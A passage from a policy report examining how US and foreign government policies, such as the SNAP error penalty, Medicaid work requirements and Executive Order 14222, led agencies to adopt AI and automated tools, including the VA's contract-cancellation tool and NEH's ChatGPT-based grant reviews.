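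| Nevada | SAS Payment Integrity for Food Assistance, which gives possible errors a risk score | In use, at a cost of about $1 million | $130,000 in monthly overpayments found during the first two months |
| West Virginia | The same SAS product | Bought for nearly $900,000, with full operation expected in early 2027 | None yet |
| Florida | Machine learning to reduce the error rate | Lawmakers approved $4 million in 2026 | None yet |
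| New York City | AI that finds mismatched calculations before staff process a case | In use | No figures |

Several sources link the adoption of these tools to the penalty. SAS, a data analysis company, cites the 6% threshold in its announcement of Nevada's purchase. Another SAS announcement quotes an employee who says such software has gone from a "nice-to-have" to a "must-have". States Newsroom's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) reports that a senior Michigan official described the tool to state senators while explaining how his department was complying with the new law. Garcia, in *Florida may hire an AI vendor*, traces Florida's $4 million to the federal cuts.

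The way Nevada's benefits are funded also supports this explanation. The federal government pays for them until October 2027, so preventing an overpayment doesn't yet save the state any benefit money. There is no good evidence that Congress expected states to respond by adopting AI, so the adoption looks unintended.

The $150,000 in "potential" errors that MiCARA found is small next to Michigan's SNAP spending. The state had more than 1.4 million people on SNAP in July 2025, according to ACLU of Michigan's *Michigan’s Concerning Use of AI to Assess SNAP Applications* (2026). If each receives about $180 a month, the state pays out roughly $750 million in three months. MiCARA would have to find about 50 times as much in that time to lower the error rate by one percentage point. The comparison is a little unfair to the tool, because it reviewed only some cases and an error can recur every month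 until someone corrects it. But the $150,000 also includes any correct cases that the tool flagged, and Michigan hasn't disclosed how many there were.

Nevada's figure comes from the vendor and counts only overpayments. The state has said the tool hasn't caused any wrongful denials or delays, but has not published the share of flags that were correct.

States could test these tools cheaply. They already examine a random sample of cases in depth to calculate the error rate, so they could run the software on the same cases and report how many real errors it caught and how many correct payments it flagged. Amanda Renteria, the head of the civic technology nonprofit Code for America, suggests trying a tool in small counties first and watching for sudden falls in eligibility, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026). States can also reduce errors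 without buying AI by changing their procedures, which Code for America is helping them do.

### Federal rules on automated food aid decisions

States need federal permission for most of these tools. In USDA's *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025), a February 2025 memo, the US Department of Agriculture separates software into two groups:

- For bots that follow fixed rules and leave judgement to staff, a state generally only has to notify the department.
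- For AI, and for any other software that flags cases for extra review, a state needs approval before it starts.

To get approval, a state must explain how it will limit bias and monitor accuracy, and how staff will trace what the software did if someone appeals. The memo carries a notice that guidance generally lacks the force of law.

It is unclear whether Michigan obtained approval. In July 2026, the ACLU of Michigan asked the state whether it had, and also asked for evidence that the tool works. The group is particularly worried about complicated applications and applicants whose first language isn't English, according to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026). In August, seven members of Congress raised similar concerns about Florida's plan. The federal rules on high-impact AI don't cover state agencies.

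SNAP rules generally leave the decision to approve or refuse a claim to merit staff, meaning public employees hired under civil service rules. Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia say their tools only assist these workers. But the US Department of Agriculture's list of accepted bots includes one in Texas that starts the process of cutting people off. It compares SNAP records with death records, and if a person who lives alone matches perfectly, it updates the case to send a notice of adverse action. Texas only had to notify the department because this is ordinary data matching, whereas a machine learning tool that suggests which files a caseworker should read needs approval. The requirement depends more on the technique than on the possible harm, although an exact match with a death record is much stronger evidence than a risk score.

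### Michigan's earlier fraud system

Michigan has already had a serious failure with automated benefit checks. In 2013 its unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, which compared claimants' reports with employers' records. When the two differed, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used. It could treat a missing reply as evidence of fraud. It sometimes averaged a worker's pay over a quarter, the same mistake Australia later made with Robodebt.

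The penalty for fraud could be four times the benefit, so someone accused of wrongly receiving $1,000 could owe $5,000, including repayment. MiDAS wrongly accused about 40,000 people in its first two years. The state later reviewed 22,000 of the fraud findings and decided that 93% did not involve fraud.

MiDAS had a low share of correct findings, and it also turned its matches directly into accusations and bills. Most matches in European air passenger screening were wrong too, but officials reviewed each one before acting on it. MiCARA is safer than MiDAS in this respect because an eligibility specialist makes the decision, but how much safer depends on how carefully specialists check its flags. A state that stands to save tens of millions of dollars has little reason to encourage them to reject many flags.

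### The Medicaid work requirement

The Medicaid clause in the U.S. Congress's *H.R. 1*, section 71119, applies mainly to adults aged 19 to 64 who qualify through the programme's expansion to people on low incomes. From January 2027 they must spend at least 80 hours a month on work, community service or a work programme, or study at least half-time. They can also meet the requirement by earning at least $580 a month, the equivalent of 80 hours at the federal minimum wage. Someone paid $20 an hour would earn that in 29 hours.

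Medicaid's work requirement exempts parents of children aged 13 or under, people with serious medical conditions and several other groups. It also exempts members of SNAP households who are subject to SNAP's own work rules. A state that wrongly closes a family's SNAP case may therefore also remove the easiest proof that someone in the family can keep Medicaid.

The work requirement clause comes closer to describing software than the SNAP penalty does. It directs states to use payroll records, medical claims and other reliable information before asking people for documents, and it provides grants for the "systems" states need. Congress clearly expected data matching, but the clause doesn't mention AI or say how a system should make decisions.

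In June 2026 the federal agency that oversees Medicaid set out the procedure in CMS's *Medicaid Program; Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals* (2026). It works roughly as follows:

1. The state searches its own records and outside data for evidence that the person is exempt or has done enough hours.
2. If the records are missing or conflict with what the person reported, the state asks the person for more information.
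3. If it still can't confirm compliance, it sends a notice and gives the person 30 days to respond. Existing members stay covered during this period.
4. If the person doesn't show that they comply or are exempt, the state checks whether they qualify for coverage in another way. If not, it must refuse or end coverage, and the person can ask for a hearing.

From 2028 states must demand documents whenever they are reasonably available, according to Health Policy Alternatives' *Medicaid Program; Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals* (2026), a summary of the rule. States can't refuse someone solely for lacking a document that doesn't exist, which protects a person who cares for a neighbour without pay, for example. The procedure doesn't leave the decision to an algorithm, but the state still refuses people, including such carers, if a data match fails and they don't answer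 its letter.

The workload makes automation hard to avoid. About 20 million people were in the Medicaid expansion group in fiscal 2025, and most will have to renew every six months, which means up to 40 million checks a year. If each check took 15 minutes, they would take 10 million hours a year, the work of more than 5,500 full-time staff.

### Arkansas's 2018 requirement

Arkansas tried a similar rule in 2018, under a federal waiver. It also required 80 hours a month, and people who missed three months lost coverage for the rest of the year. At first, people had to report online unless the state could exempt them using its own data. About 18,000 people lost coverage before a federal judge stopped the programme in March 2019. Harvard researchers found that more than 95% of the people the rule targeted already met it or should have been exempt, and that the rule did not increase employment.

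Most of the losses therefore probably came from problems with reporting. Georgetown CCF, a research centre that opposes the new requirement, blames confusion and administrative burdens for losses in earlier state programmes (*New Federal Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements Rule Threatens Coverage for Vulnerable Americans*, 2026). CMS, which supports the requirement, also acknowledges that clear rules and accessible ways to report affect whether people comply.

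Data matching could prevent many such losses. Suppose a state checks 100,000 people, of whom 95,000 qualify because they comply or are exempt, and that 40% of those who get a letter fail to answer it properly. If records confirm 80% of the people who qualify, the other 19,000 will get letters and 7,600 of them will lose coverage. The 5,000 people who don't comply will lose it too, so about 60% of those cut off will be people who qualify. If records confirm 90%, only 3,800 people will lose coverage wrongly. Unlike in MiDAS, automation helps people here as long as the state uses it to confirm that they qualify and never to conclude that they don't.

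### Systems for the 2027 deadline

CMS acknowledges on its guidance page, *Community Engagement*, that the Medicaid work requirement will make major system changes necessary. Most of what states have described is ordinary data matching. About ten states plan to check school attendance against the National Student Clearinghouse, a database of enrolment records, according to KFF Health News' *States Rush To Figure Out How To Enforce Trump’s Medicaid Work Requirements*. CMS is also building a tool called Emmy to give states access to more data.

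When KFF, a health policy research group, surveyed states in early 2026, Arkansas, Missouri and Oklahoma planned to use AI to help people find and upload documents. No results have been published. An AI assistant could reduce coverage losses like those in Arkansas in 2018 by helping people upload pay slips, but it could also misread a slip and make a person who worked 84 hours appear to have worked 48.

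A lack of time may limit data matching more than technology does. More than half of the states told KFF that they didn't have enough time to add new data sources. CMS published its rule only seven months before the deadline, and several stakeholders have questioned whether states can build the systems in time, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Nebraska started enforcing the requirement in May 2026, a month before the rule came out.

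Contractors are doing much of the work. KFF Health News' *States Pay Deloitte, Others Millions To Comply With Trump Law* reports that system changes for the new Medicaid and SNAP rules will cost at least $45.6 million in five states alone. Ten companies, including Deloitte and Accenture, have pledged $600 million in discounts and free services. Fierce Healthcare's *10 Medicaid vendors pledge $600M in discounted, free services* reports that states expected to pay between $3 million and $10 million each for the eligibility systems. Even at $10 million each, 40 states and the District of Columbia would pay $410 million in total, so the pledge must include other services or measure savings from high list prices.

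CMS has published lists of vendors, but its *Pledges from Medicaid Tech Companies* warns that a listing is not an endorsement or a finding that a product meets federal requirements. States therefore have to test the products themselves. Administering work requirements can also be expensive. In Georgia, the only state that kept an earlier work requirement running, the programme had cost $109 million by late 2025, of which $34 million went on health benefits, according to WUSF (2025).

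MACPAC's *Implementing Community Engagement Requirements in Medicaid* (2026), a report from Congress's Medicaid advisers, recommends a federal evaluation plan that covers at least the requirements' effects on employment, health and spending. Measuring wrongful losses of coverage would also be useful, and states could start by counting the people who lose coverage for noncompliance and later prove that they had complied.

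## US contract reviews by language model

Executive Order 14222, which President Trump signed on 26 February 2025, put pressure on agencies by giving them 30 days to review their contracts and grants. At the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs 170 hospitals for former members of the armed forces, a new recruit wrote a program that used a language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, to pick out contracts to cancel. At the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a small agency that funds scholarship and museums, an official used ChatGPT to produce reasons for ending grants.

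### What the order requires

The order's official text in the Federal Register, *Implementing the President's "Department of Government Efficiency" Cost Efficiency Initiative* (2025), requires each agency head to review every contract and grant it covers. Agencies must end or change them "where appropriate" and lawful, to cut spending or advance the administration's policies. They must also consult the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House team that Trump created in January 2025 to reduce spending. The order exempts immigration enforcement, so the review did not cover ICE's contracts with Palantir.

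The order never mentions AI. The only technology it requires in each agency is a system for recording payments, with a short written justification for each payment, and a similar system for travel. Neither system would determine whether a contract was worth keeping.

The deadline made manual review very hard at a large agency. The VA says it has 76,000 contracts, and other accounts put the number at about 90,000. At half an hour each, reading 76,000 contracts would take 38,000 hours. The order left 22 working days, so the VA would have needed about 216 people working full time. By 17 March, when the developer of the VA's tool started work, ten working days remained and the VA would have needed 475 people. The order provided no extra reviewers and restricted the appointment of new contracting officers during the review.

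Sahil Lavingia, who wrote the tool, told ProPublica (2025), an investigative news organisation, that nobody could review so many contracts in 30 days without writing code, and that "even then it's not really possible". This is strong evidence that the order led to the tool. The adoption also looks unintended, since there is no sign that the order's drafters had such a tool in mind. The White House budget office's instruction to speed up the use of AI can't explain the tool, because the instruction came in April, after the tool was written.

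### How the VA tool worked

Lavingia was a software engineer who had founded Gumroad, a small e-commerce company. He had no experience of government or health care and no formal training in AI. He wrote the first version of the tool on his second day, using AI to help with the code. It worked in four steps:

1. The program took the first 10,000 characters of each contract, or about 2,500 words.
2. It sent them to an older OpenAI model, which extracted details such as the contract number and total value.
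3. It sent the same opening pages to the model again, with instructions for deciding whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one the VA could cancel.
4. Lavingia put the munchable contracts at the top of a list and gave it to VA employees.

The opening pages of a government contract usually contain only summary information, so the model often judged a service without a full description of it. OpenAI had models that could process more than 50 times as much text, but Lavingia said he had to use one that the VA already had under contract.

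His instructions told the model to spare contracts that directly supported patient care and to flag services that VA staff could perform themselves, "soft services" such as administrative support, and work related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). He didn't define DEI or explain which contracts federal law required. The model also had to judge whether prices were reasonable without any information about normal prices.

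ProPublica found that the instructions corrected the model's past mistakes only where it had failed to flag a contract. Lavingia thought a DOGE colleague had probably complained that an earlier version was not aggressive enough. A tool corrected only for flagging too few contracts will tend to flag more and more lawful, useful ones.

### Errors in the VA results

The model flagged more than 2,000 contracts. Nearly all of its explanations mentioned distance from direct patient care, and about a third included the argument that VA staff could do the work.

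| Contract | Model's reason for flagging it | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Internet service for VA offices | Several layers removed from patient care, and staff could probably do it | The VA can't run its offices without internet access |
| Maintenance of ceiling lifts that move patients | No evidence that it involved essential medical procedures | The model had found no details of the contract at all |
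| Work on accurate medical records and billing | A "soft service" | The model itself described the work as essential |

The ceiling lift contract shows how the instructions handled missing information. The model marked every field "not found" and then treated the contract as administrative support. Sending unreadable contracts to a person would have prevented this error.

The model also put the value of about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. Sometimes it read an outdated version of the contract, and sometimes it picked an unrelated number from the page. Accurate values were available in USASpending, a public database. A quick calculation would also have exposed the mistake. At $34 million each, they would have been worth about $37.4 billion. The VA's contracts were worth a little over $67 billion in total, according to The Hospitalist, a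 medical news publication, so just over 1% of the contracts would have accounted for more than half of that total.

More than 500 contracts were flagged because VA staff could supposedly take over the work, but the department had a hiring freeze and planned to cut about 80,000 jobs. Lavingia acknowledged that outside companies might do some of this work better.

### What the VA cancelled

Pete Kasperowicz, the VA's press secretary, defended the review as a "commonsense precedent". He said contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times, and that the department would not cancel veterans' services without a plan to replace them.

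By June 2025 ProPublica had identified at least two dozen contracts on the tool's list that the VA had cancelled. They included maintenance of a gene sequencing device used in cancer research, analysis of blood samples for a research project, and tools for measuring and improving nursing care. The total may be higher, because the VA had not given Congress details of the cancellations. A contract's presence on the list doesn't prove that the list led to its cancellation.

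News coverage sometimes attributes too many of the VA's contract cancellations to the tool. VA officials put the total at nearly 600, but most of these must have come before the tool. The Revolving Door Project's *Agency Breakdown Department of Veterans Affairs VA* (2026) reports that DOGE announced 875 VA cancellations on 25 February, the day before Trump signed the order. The watchdog group POGO reports that the VA gave the number as 585 on 3 March, two weeks before Lavingia started, and later reduced it to 447. The VA would therefore have cancelled hundreds of contracts without the tool. The tool extended the search to far more contracts than staff had time to read.

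On 13 June 2025 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King asked the VA's acting inspector general to investigate the cancellations, according to the law firm PilieroMazza (2025).

### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

The humanities case is better documented because grant recipients sued. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, Judge McMahon (2026) reconstructed the process from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony.

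In early 2025 NEH staff reviewed the grants awarded under President Biden. They rated each one high, medium, low or "not applicable" for its connection to DEI, environmental justice and "gender ideology", which Trump had told agencies to stop funding. On 12 March two DOGE officials, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met the agency's leaders. Neither had worked in government or managed grants before joining the administration. Fox then looked for reasons to end grants that staff had marked "not applicable".

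Fox pasted short grant descriptions into ChatGPT and asked about each, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He wanted a yes or no and an explanation of under 120 characters. The spreadsheet covers 1,162 descriptions, according to the ACLS (2026), a federation of scholarly societies and one of the plaintiffs. Fox did not define DEI, and he and Cavanaugh did not read the grant applications.

The answers included the following:

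- A museum's whale skeleton exhibit counted as DEI because the museum wanted to make it "inclusive".
- Digitising recordings of Boston Pops concerts counted because it would share "valuable cultural heritage".
- Restoring a Dutch colonial house in Albany counted because it celebrated historic architecture and culture.
- An edition of ancient Roman laws counted because it would contribute to understanding Roman history.

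McMahon suggested that ChatGPT might have inferred that Fox wanted grounds for termination and supplied them. That is possible, but the wording of the question is a simpler explanation, because almost any project about people can "relate at all" to diversity or inclusion. At the VA, where DEI was only one of several criteria and the model had little information about each contract's purpose, it flagged very few contracts for DEI.

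ChatGPT mainly supplied written reasons for cancellations that DOGE had largely decided on already. DOGE listed about 1,477 grants to cancel and spared only about 40. McMahon found that DOGE had ended 1,057 of the listed grants because it associated them with DEI, so it cancelled roughly 400 others without that label. Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chair, asked Fox to spare projects whose explanations showed no DEI component, but Fox and Cavanaugh refused, so a "no" from ChatGPT did little to protect a grant.

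This weakens the link to Executive Order 14222. McMahon lists it among the orders that preceded the terminations, but the notices to grantees cited a different order, on shrinking the federal bureaucracy. The workload didn't require AI either. Two people spending five minutes on each description could have read all 1,162 in about six working days, and NEH staff had already rated the grants by hand. DOGE still wanted to move quickly. Fox told McDonald on 31 March that there was "pressure from the top", but Cavanaugh later testified that this was only a tactic.

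### The court's ruling

In 2025 McMahon temporarily blocked the terminations on free speech grounds, before the plaintiffs had evidence about ChatGPT. She did not yet think the plaintiffs had shown that DOGE probably lacked the authority to end the grants, but further documents and testimony changed her view. On 7 May 2026 she ruled that the terminations violated the First Amendment and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. *Federal judge sides with Oregon and federal councils* (Blair, 2025) reports that a judge in Oregon had already ruled against the government in August 2025 over grants to state humanities councils.

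The government argued that any discrimination in the classifications came from ChatGPT, not from the government. McMahon rejected this because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. Fox had also defended some of the answers under oath. For example, he agreed that a documentary about Jewish women forced into slave labour during the Holocaust was related to DEI because it focused on Jewish culture and women's voices.

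McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the termination notices and barred it from ending the grants again on similar grounds. Her order doesn't require immediate payment, and the NEH can still end a grant for lawful reasons.

### Official accounts and the evidence

In both agencies, officials described the AI as one step in a process that people controlled.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Lavingia said people reviewed every contract before cancellation | Many VA employees told ProPublica they couldn't even see who made the final decisions |
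| Lavingia said VA staff corrected the wrong contract values | ProPublica gives no evidence beyond his statement |
| Fox said ChatGPT's answers were an "intermediary step" | Neither he nor the government named a grant he had spared after disagreeing with an answer |
| The government said the NEH's acting chair made the decisions | McDonald wrote to Fox that "it's your decision", and DOGE sent the notices with his typed signature |
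| The government presented 27 documents as the full record | It later produced about 3,700 more, including the first to mention ChatGPT |

The evidence contradicts the official account of the humanities grants but doesn't settle what happened at the VA. The small number of known cancellations could mean that staff rejected most of the model's suggestions, or that the VA had not finished or disclosed its decisions. The reviews may not have been thorough, because even before Lavingia arrived, employees sometimes had only a few hours to defend a contract, and an internal email limited them to 255 characters.

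McDonald was the official legally responsible for the grants, but nobody told him that ChatGPT had written the explanations on the spreadsheet. He testified that he did not consider AI an appropriate tool for choosing which grants to end.

### Software without a purchase

Buying a system usually creates a public record. When ICE bought ImmigrationOS, its notice listed the supplier, the price, the functions and the presidential order behind the purchase. Officials can also ask about security, testing and accuracy before they sign the contract.

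Lavingia needed only the contract files, a laptop and a model that the VA already had under contract. When the VA signed that agreement, it could check the supplier and the price, but not instructions that would be written later. Using the model for a new purpose didn't require a new purchase, so there was no new tender or contract to review. The order may even have encouraged this approach, because it froze most agency credit cards for 30 days, which made small software purchases harder.

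A self-made tool is also easy to change. An agency that wanted a supplier's product to flag more contracts might have to negotiate and pay for the change. Lavingia could make his own tool do so by editing a few sentences, which would leave no procurement record.

Other controls did apply. *Sahil Lavingia's DOGE diary* quotes his complaint that security rules stopped him installing common programming tools on his government laptop. The rules limited the software he could install, but not the judgements he could ask an approved model to make. Federal AI inventories come out once a year, too late to prevent mistakes by a program an employee writes in a day.

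Outsiders learned about the two tools in different ways. In late March 2025 Lavingia published a version of his code online, with approval from Elon Musk, who was then running DOGE. Some VA contractors contacted him to ask why they had lost contracts or how to keep them. Humanities grantees could not do the same, because their termination notices did not mention ChatGPT. In March 2026, 11 months after the grants ended, the ACLS and its fellow plaintiffs published the question Fox had used.

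## What the cases share and where they differ

In most of the cases, including the VA contract tool and Robodebt, a policy created more work than existing staff could do and did not specify how to do it. The VA had its tool about three weeks after Executive Order 14222, while Robodebt took 16 months to get from the Australian budget to mass letters.

| Policy | Does the text name AI? | Pressure | System | Type of software | Evidence of a link | Who first found harm |
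|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US tariffs and the 2026 customs order | No | More to check | Detective Border | Machine learning | White House statements, though CBP used AI earlier | No independent test yet |
| The same tariffs, for brokers | No | More entries | UPS's customs clearance | AI agents | The chief executive's account | No reported harm |
| US forced-labour law | No | Burden of proof | Supply-chain maps | Machine learning | Fairly strong for CBP, timing for importers | No reported harm |
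| US deportation order | No | More arrests, then a daily goal | ImmigrationOS and ELITE | Language models and an address score | ICE's procurement notice | Journalists and Oregon lawyers |
| EU travel authorisation law | No, but it names an algorithm | More travellers to screen | ETIAS | Written rules | The law itself | Not yet in use |
| British visa processing | No law covered the tool | Faster decisions | Streaming tool | Risk grading | Circumstantial | Borders inspector |
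| Australia's 2015 budget | No | Booked savings, burden of proof | Robodebt | Fixed formula | Royal Commission | Government lawyers, before launch |
| Dutch anti-fraud savings | No | Booked savings | Tax authority's risk model | Machine learning | Parliamentary inquiry | Data protection authority, on nationality |
| US food aid penalty | No | Penalty for error | MiCARA and SAS tools | AI, risk scores and written rules | State and supplier statements | None confirmed |
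| US Medicaid work rules | No | Deadline, burden of proof | Record matching | Mostly fixed rules | CMS says states need new systems | Too early to tell |
| US spending order | No | 30-day deadline | VA contract tool | Language model | The developer's account | ProPublica |

The quality of the evidence depends partly on how badly each case went. The Australian and Dutch links are well documented because inquiries could demand the papers, and the humanities grants are well documented because the grantees sued. There is much less documentation for tools that work, or that fail without anyone noticing.

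### Kinds of pressure

Rising volume is the most common pressure. It explains UPS's automation almost by itself, and it affects CBP even without a new order. On 30 April 2026, five weeks before Trump signed the customs order, CBP asked companies for AI that could help analyse scans of vehicles and cargo. It wanted to scan more vehicles and cargo, spend less time on each scan and reduce officers' workload, according to CDO Magazine's *US Customs and Border Protection Seeks AI Tools* (2026).

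The clearest numerical target is ICE's, but officials disagree about whether it exists. Bloomberg Government's *White House Denies 3,000-a-Day Arrest Target as Court Limits ICE* reports that the White House later denied having a target of 3,000 arrests a day. Techdirt's *ICE Officers Admit To Arrest Quotas During Court Testimony* reports an officer's testimony that his team had a "verbal order" to aim for eight arrests a day. When a target is only spoken, an auditor has no document to compare with a later software purchase.

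Savings that a government has already counted in its budget are harder to abandon than a target for arrests. The need to deliver those savings made income averaging hard to question in Australia, and it kept Dutch staff looking for mistakes after they had found little fraud.

The SNAP penalty makes states pay for errors, and importers face a similar pressure. The customs order (Federal Register, 2026) directs officials to keep reduced penalties at or above half the original amount, with rare exceptions, and to stop reducing penalties for repeat offenders. An importer facing a $100,000 penalty would then usually have to pay at least $50,000, which increases the value of software that catches wrong tariff codes before filing.

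Short deadlines harm testing most directly, as with the VA tool that Lavingia wrote on his second day and the Dutch model that officials finished over a long weekend.

A new burden of proof affects companies and individuals differently. An importer that has to show where its cotton came from can buy a supply-chain map, but an Australian who had to find old payslips had no such option. A lawyer quoted in LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, described the Australian case as shifting the onus. That shift also made each extra check nearly free for the department.

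Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefit system, the two schemes with the most documented harm, both had savings booked in the budget and put the burden of proof on claimants. Robodebt used simple division, while the Dutch system used machine learning. This suggests that the type of software matters less than what happens to people who can't prove their case.

### Unstated and unintended adoption

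Robodebt and the Detective Border are the clearest cases of unstated adoption, because officials already had the software in mind. Navarro discussed the Detective Border's purpose before his newspaper article of 7 June, telling reporters on a call about the customs order that the government would soon be able to track every shipment leaving every port in real time (Transport Topics, 2026).

The adoption of ImmigrationOS, the Dutch tax model, the SNAP tools, the VA tool and UPS's automation looks unintended, because there is no good evidence that the policymakers had software in mind. The British visa tool can't be classified with any confidence because its link to a particular policy is uncertain. ETIAS and SyRI belong in neither group because the law named them.

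Some laws push agencies towards autonomous equipment but mention AI only in a definition, or not at all. The US budget law of July 2025 bars CBP from spending certain funds on border surveillance towers unless the agency has tested them and accepted that they work autonomously. ETO AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 90004* (2025) shows that the section defines "autonomous" as applying AI or similar techniques. Biometric Update describes a DHS funding law with a similar restriction that never mentions AI and takes its definition of "autonomous" from another statute. A keyword search for AI would find the first law and miss the second, although both push CBP towards the same kind of equipment. The second is close to a direct order to buy AI, even though its text meets the test for indirect adoption.

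### Falling costs and sales efforts

Cheaper AI can't explain the older cases. The Dutch model dates from 2013 and Robodebt from 2015, long before anyone could buy a capable language model. Robodebt's arithmetic would have been affordable decades earlier, but the savings target changed in 2015.

Cost matters much more in the recent cases. Without a cheap language model, one engineer could not have processed thousands of contracts in a few days. But the VA had announced hundreds of cancellations before the tool existed, so without it the department would probably have cancelled contracts more crudely rather than have staff read them carefully. Companies were also adopting AI before the new tariffs. Mark and Morison cite a McKinsey survey in which 78% of organisations used AI in at least one part of their business in 2024, up from 55% a year earlier. Some importers would have bought AI tools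 anyway.

Suppliers try to turn new policies into sales, as SAS did with the SNAP penalty. Retelski, head of global sales at the customs software company Webb Fontaine, argues in the company's press release *The Intelligent Border* that customs agencies should rebuild their systems around AI because parcel volumes are growing and duty exemptions are changing. This marketing depends on the policy, so it is partly a way the policy leads to adoption.

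An existing supplier has a stronger advantage. ICE justified the ImmigrationOS contract by calling Palantir the "only source" that could deliver the system in time, according to Axios' *Palantir's partnership with ICE deepens* (2025). Palantir was already processing data from several agencies and could build a prototype in under six months. This largely explains why ICE chose Palantir, but not why it wanted a system for tracking people who leave voluntarily. That task came from the January order. In the humanities case, where an official typed questions into ChatGPT, no supplier was selling anything.

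### Staff cuts and direct orders

Staff cuts could explain some of the US cases, such as the VA and SNAP, but ICE and the Dutch Benefits Service were both hiring while they expanded their use of software. Staff cuts are therefore not a necessary condition. The agencies had too few staff for the new task, which can happen even when an agency is growing.

For US federal agencies, the most serious rival explanation is that they were directly ordered to adopt AI. Frazier (2025), in *New White House AI Policies Introduce Government by AI*, argues that the budget office's April 2025 memoranda made AI the default way to improve government services. But the memoranda came too late to explain the VA tool, the humanities reviews or the start of ImmigrationOS, and they don't bind US states or foreign governments. CBP was under pressure to adopt AI before the memoranda. Defense Daily's *Senate and House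 Appropriators Agree* reports that members of Congress working on the fiscal 2023 budget thought CBP had wasted several years and wanted a plan for AI in its cargo scanners.

DOGE is a harder case because it had a general mission to "use modern technology" against waste, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). Its staff might have used language models on contracts even without a 30-day deadline. The deadline better explains why the VA tool had to read so many contracts at once.

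### Growth in federal AI use

Brookings counted more than 3,600 AI uses in the 2025 federal inventories, up 69% from 2024 and about five times the 710 in 2023. If direct orders and cheaper technology explained all of this growth, AI use should have grown at similar rates in agencies with and without new enforcement work.

| Inventory | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reporting agencies | About 2,130 (calculated) | Over 3,600 | 69% |
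| ICE | 23 | 51 | 122% |
| CBP | 59 | 83 | 41% |

ICE's list of AI uses grew much faster than the federal total, as one would expect if the deportation order mattered. CBP's grew more slowly, despite the tariffs. But ICE started with a small number, and its 28 additional uses account for only about 2% of the total increase. Most federal growth is therefore unrelated to deportation, and much of it probably comes from general encouragement to use AI. The total tripled between 2023 and 2024, before Trump's second term.

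The inventories are also a poor measure of how much work AI does. They count a small trial and a system that screens every container as one use each, so CBP could greatly expand an existing tool without adding an entry. Clearer reporting rules account for some of the growth in listed uses. Some agencies listed ordinary statistical languages such as R. The totals also leave out AI that DOGE deployed.

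Brookings also found several obstacles to adoption. Where agencies reported the stage, nearly 60% of AI uses were still at the pilot stage or earlier. Of more than 56,000 technical jobs the government had advertised since 2016, about 1,600 mentioned AI, and such postings fell after the workforce cuts of 2025. Staff cuts can therefore increase demand for software while removing the people who could introduce it safely. Agencies also start planning their budgets 18 months before the fiscal year, which is a long time in AI. Britain has similar difficulties. Only 37% of the 87 public bodies that answered a 2024 National Audit Office survey had deployed AI, according to Mark and Morison, though about 70% were piloting or planning it.

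The fast cases avoided these obstacles. ICE awarded the ImmigrationOS work 81 days after the deportation order by modifying an existing contract, and the VA tool ran on a model the department already had. New policies may speed up adoption mainly by giving officials a reason, or an excuse, to skip the steps that normally slow it down.

### Documented links and links that rest on timing

The best evidence that a policy led to adoption comes from adopters who gave the policy as their reason, as ICE did for ImmigrationOS, UPS for its customs automation, Lavingia for the VA tool and a Michigan official for MiCARA. Inquiries established the link for Robodebt and the Dutch benefit agencies, although the Dutch tax authority might have used its model even without a target.

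The evidence is mixed for CBP. The White House's *The Great Transshipment Scam* (2026) ties the customs order closely to the Detective Border but also reports that CBP had been adding machine learning and large language models to its existing targeting systems.

The links between policy and AI adoption rest on timing or circumstantial evidence for Mobile Fortify, the British visa tool, the humanities reviews and most importers. S&P Global (2026) quotes a trade specialist, Heid, who says there is a "growing belief" in the industry that AI helps CBP to spot unusual import patterns. That belief, correct or not, could lead importers to buy their own software, but few firms have said that it did.

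Even a documented reason for adopting AI doesn't show what would have happened without the policy. Officials who need money or a quick contract have a strong incentive to cite the president's latest order.

### Hiring, simpler rules and delay

Similar pressure doesn't always lead to software. ICE relied heavily on staff time when it increased arrests in the summer of 2026. Leaders told senior officials to put 80% of their officers on arrest operations and have as many as possible working seven days a week, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Those officers also had ELITE on their phones, so the extra hours supplemented the software.

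The contrast is clearer in Australia, where the 2015 budget package included both Robodebt and Taskforce Integrity, a measure that relied on seconded staff, according to the legal blog barnoldlaw (2023). After the Royal Commission, the minister for government services said the government had created thousands of permanent public service jobs, as InDaily Queensland's *Government follows robodebt report in full, meaning more humans at Centrelink* (2023) reports. By then the refunds and settlements had cost far more than the scheme saved.

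Simpler rules can also reduce the need to predict who will cheat. Alongside its data requirements, the customs order calls for larger bonds, which are guarantees that a surety company will pay CBP if the importer doesn't. It also calls for importers to hold enough assets in the United States, post a bond or do both, and it bars foreign importers from the simplified entry process for low-value goods. If a shell company disappears owing $80,000 and its bond covers $50,000, CBP can claim the $50,000 without having first identified the company as suspicious. Honest importers also have to pay for bonds.

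European governments often chose to delay collecting biometrics at the border and launching ETIAS. They could do this because the EU controlled its own timetable. A US state cannot postpone the SNAP penalty, and a VA manager could not extend the president's 30-day deadline.

No register lists the agencies that handled such pressure without software, so nobody knows how often it leads to adoption. The SNAP penalty could help answer this because the pressure varies between states. Nine states have error rates low enough to be sure of owing nothing, and researchers could compare their AI purchases with those of the other states. If both groups buy AI at the same rate, the penalty probably isn't the main cause of the purchases.

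## Rules that apply to systems classed as AI

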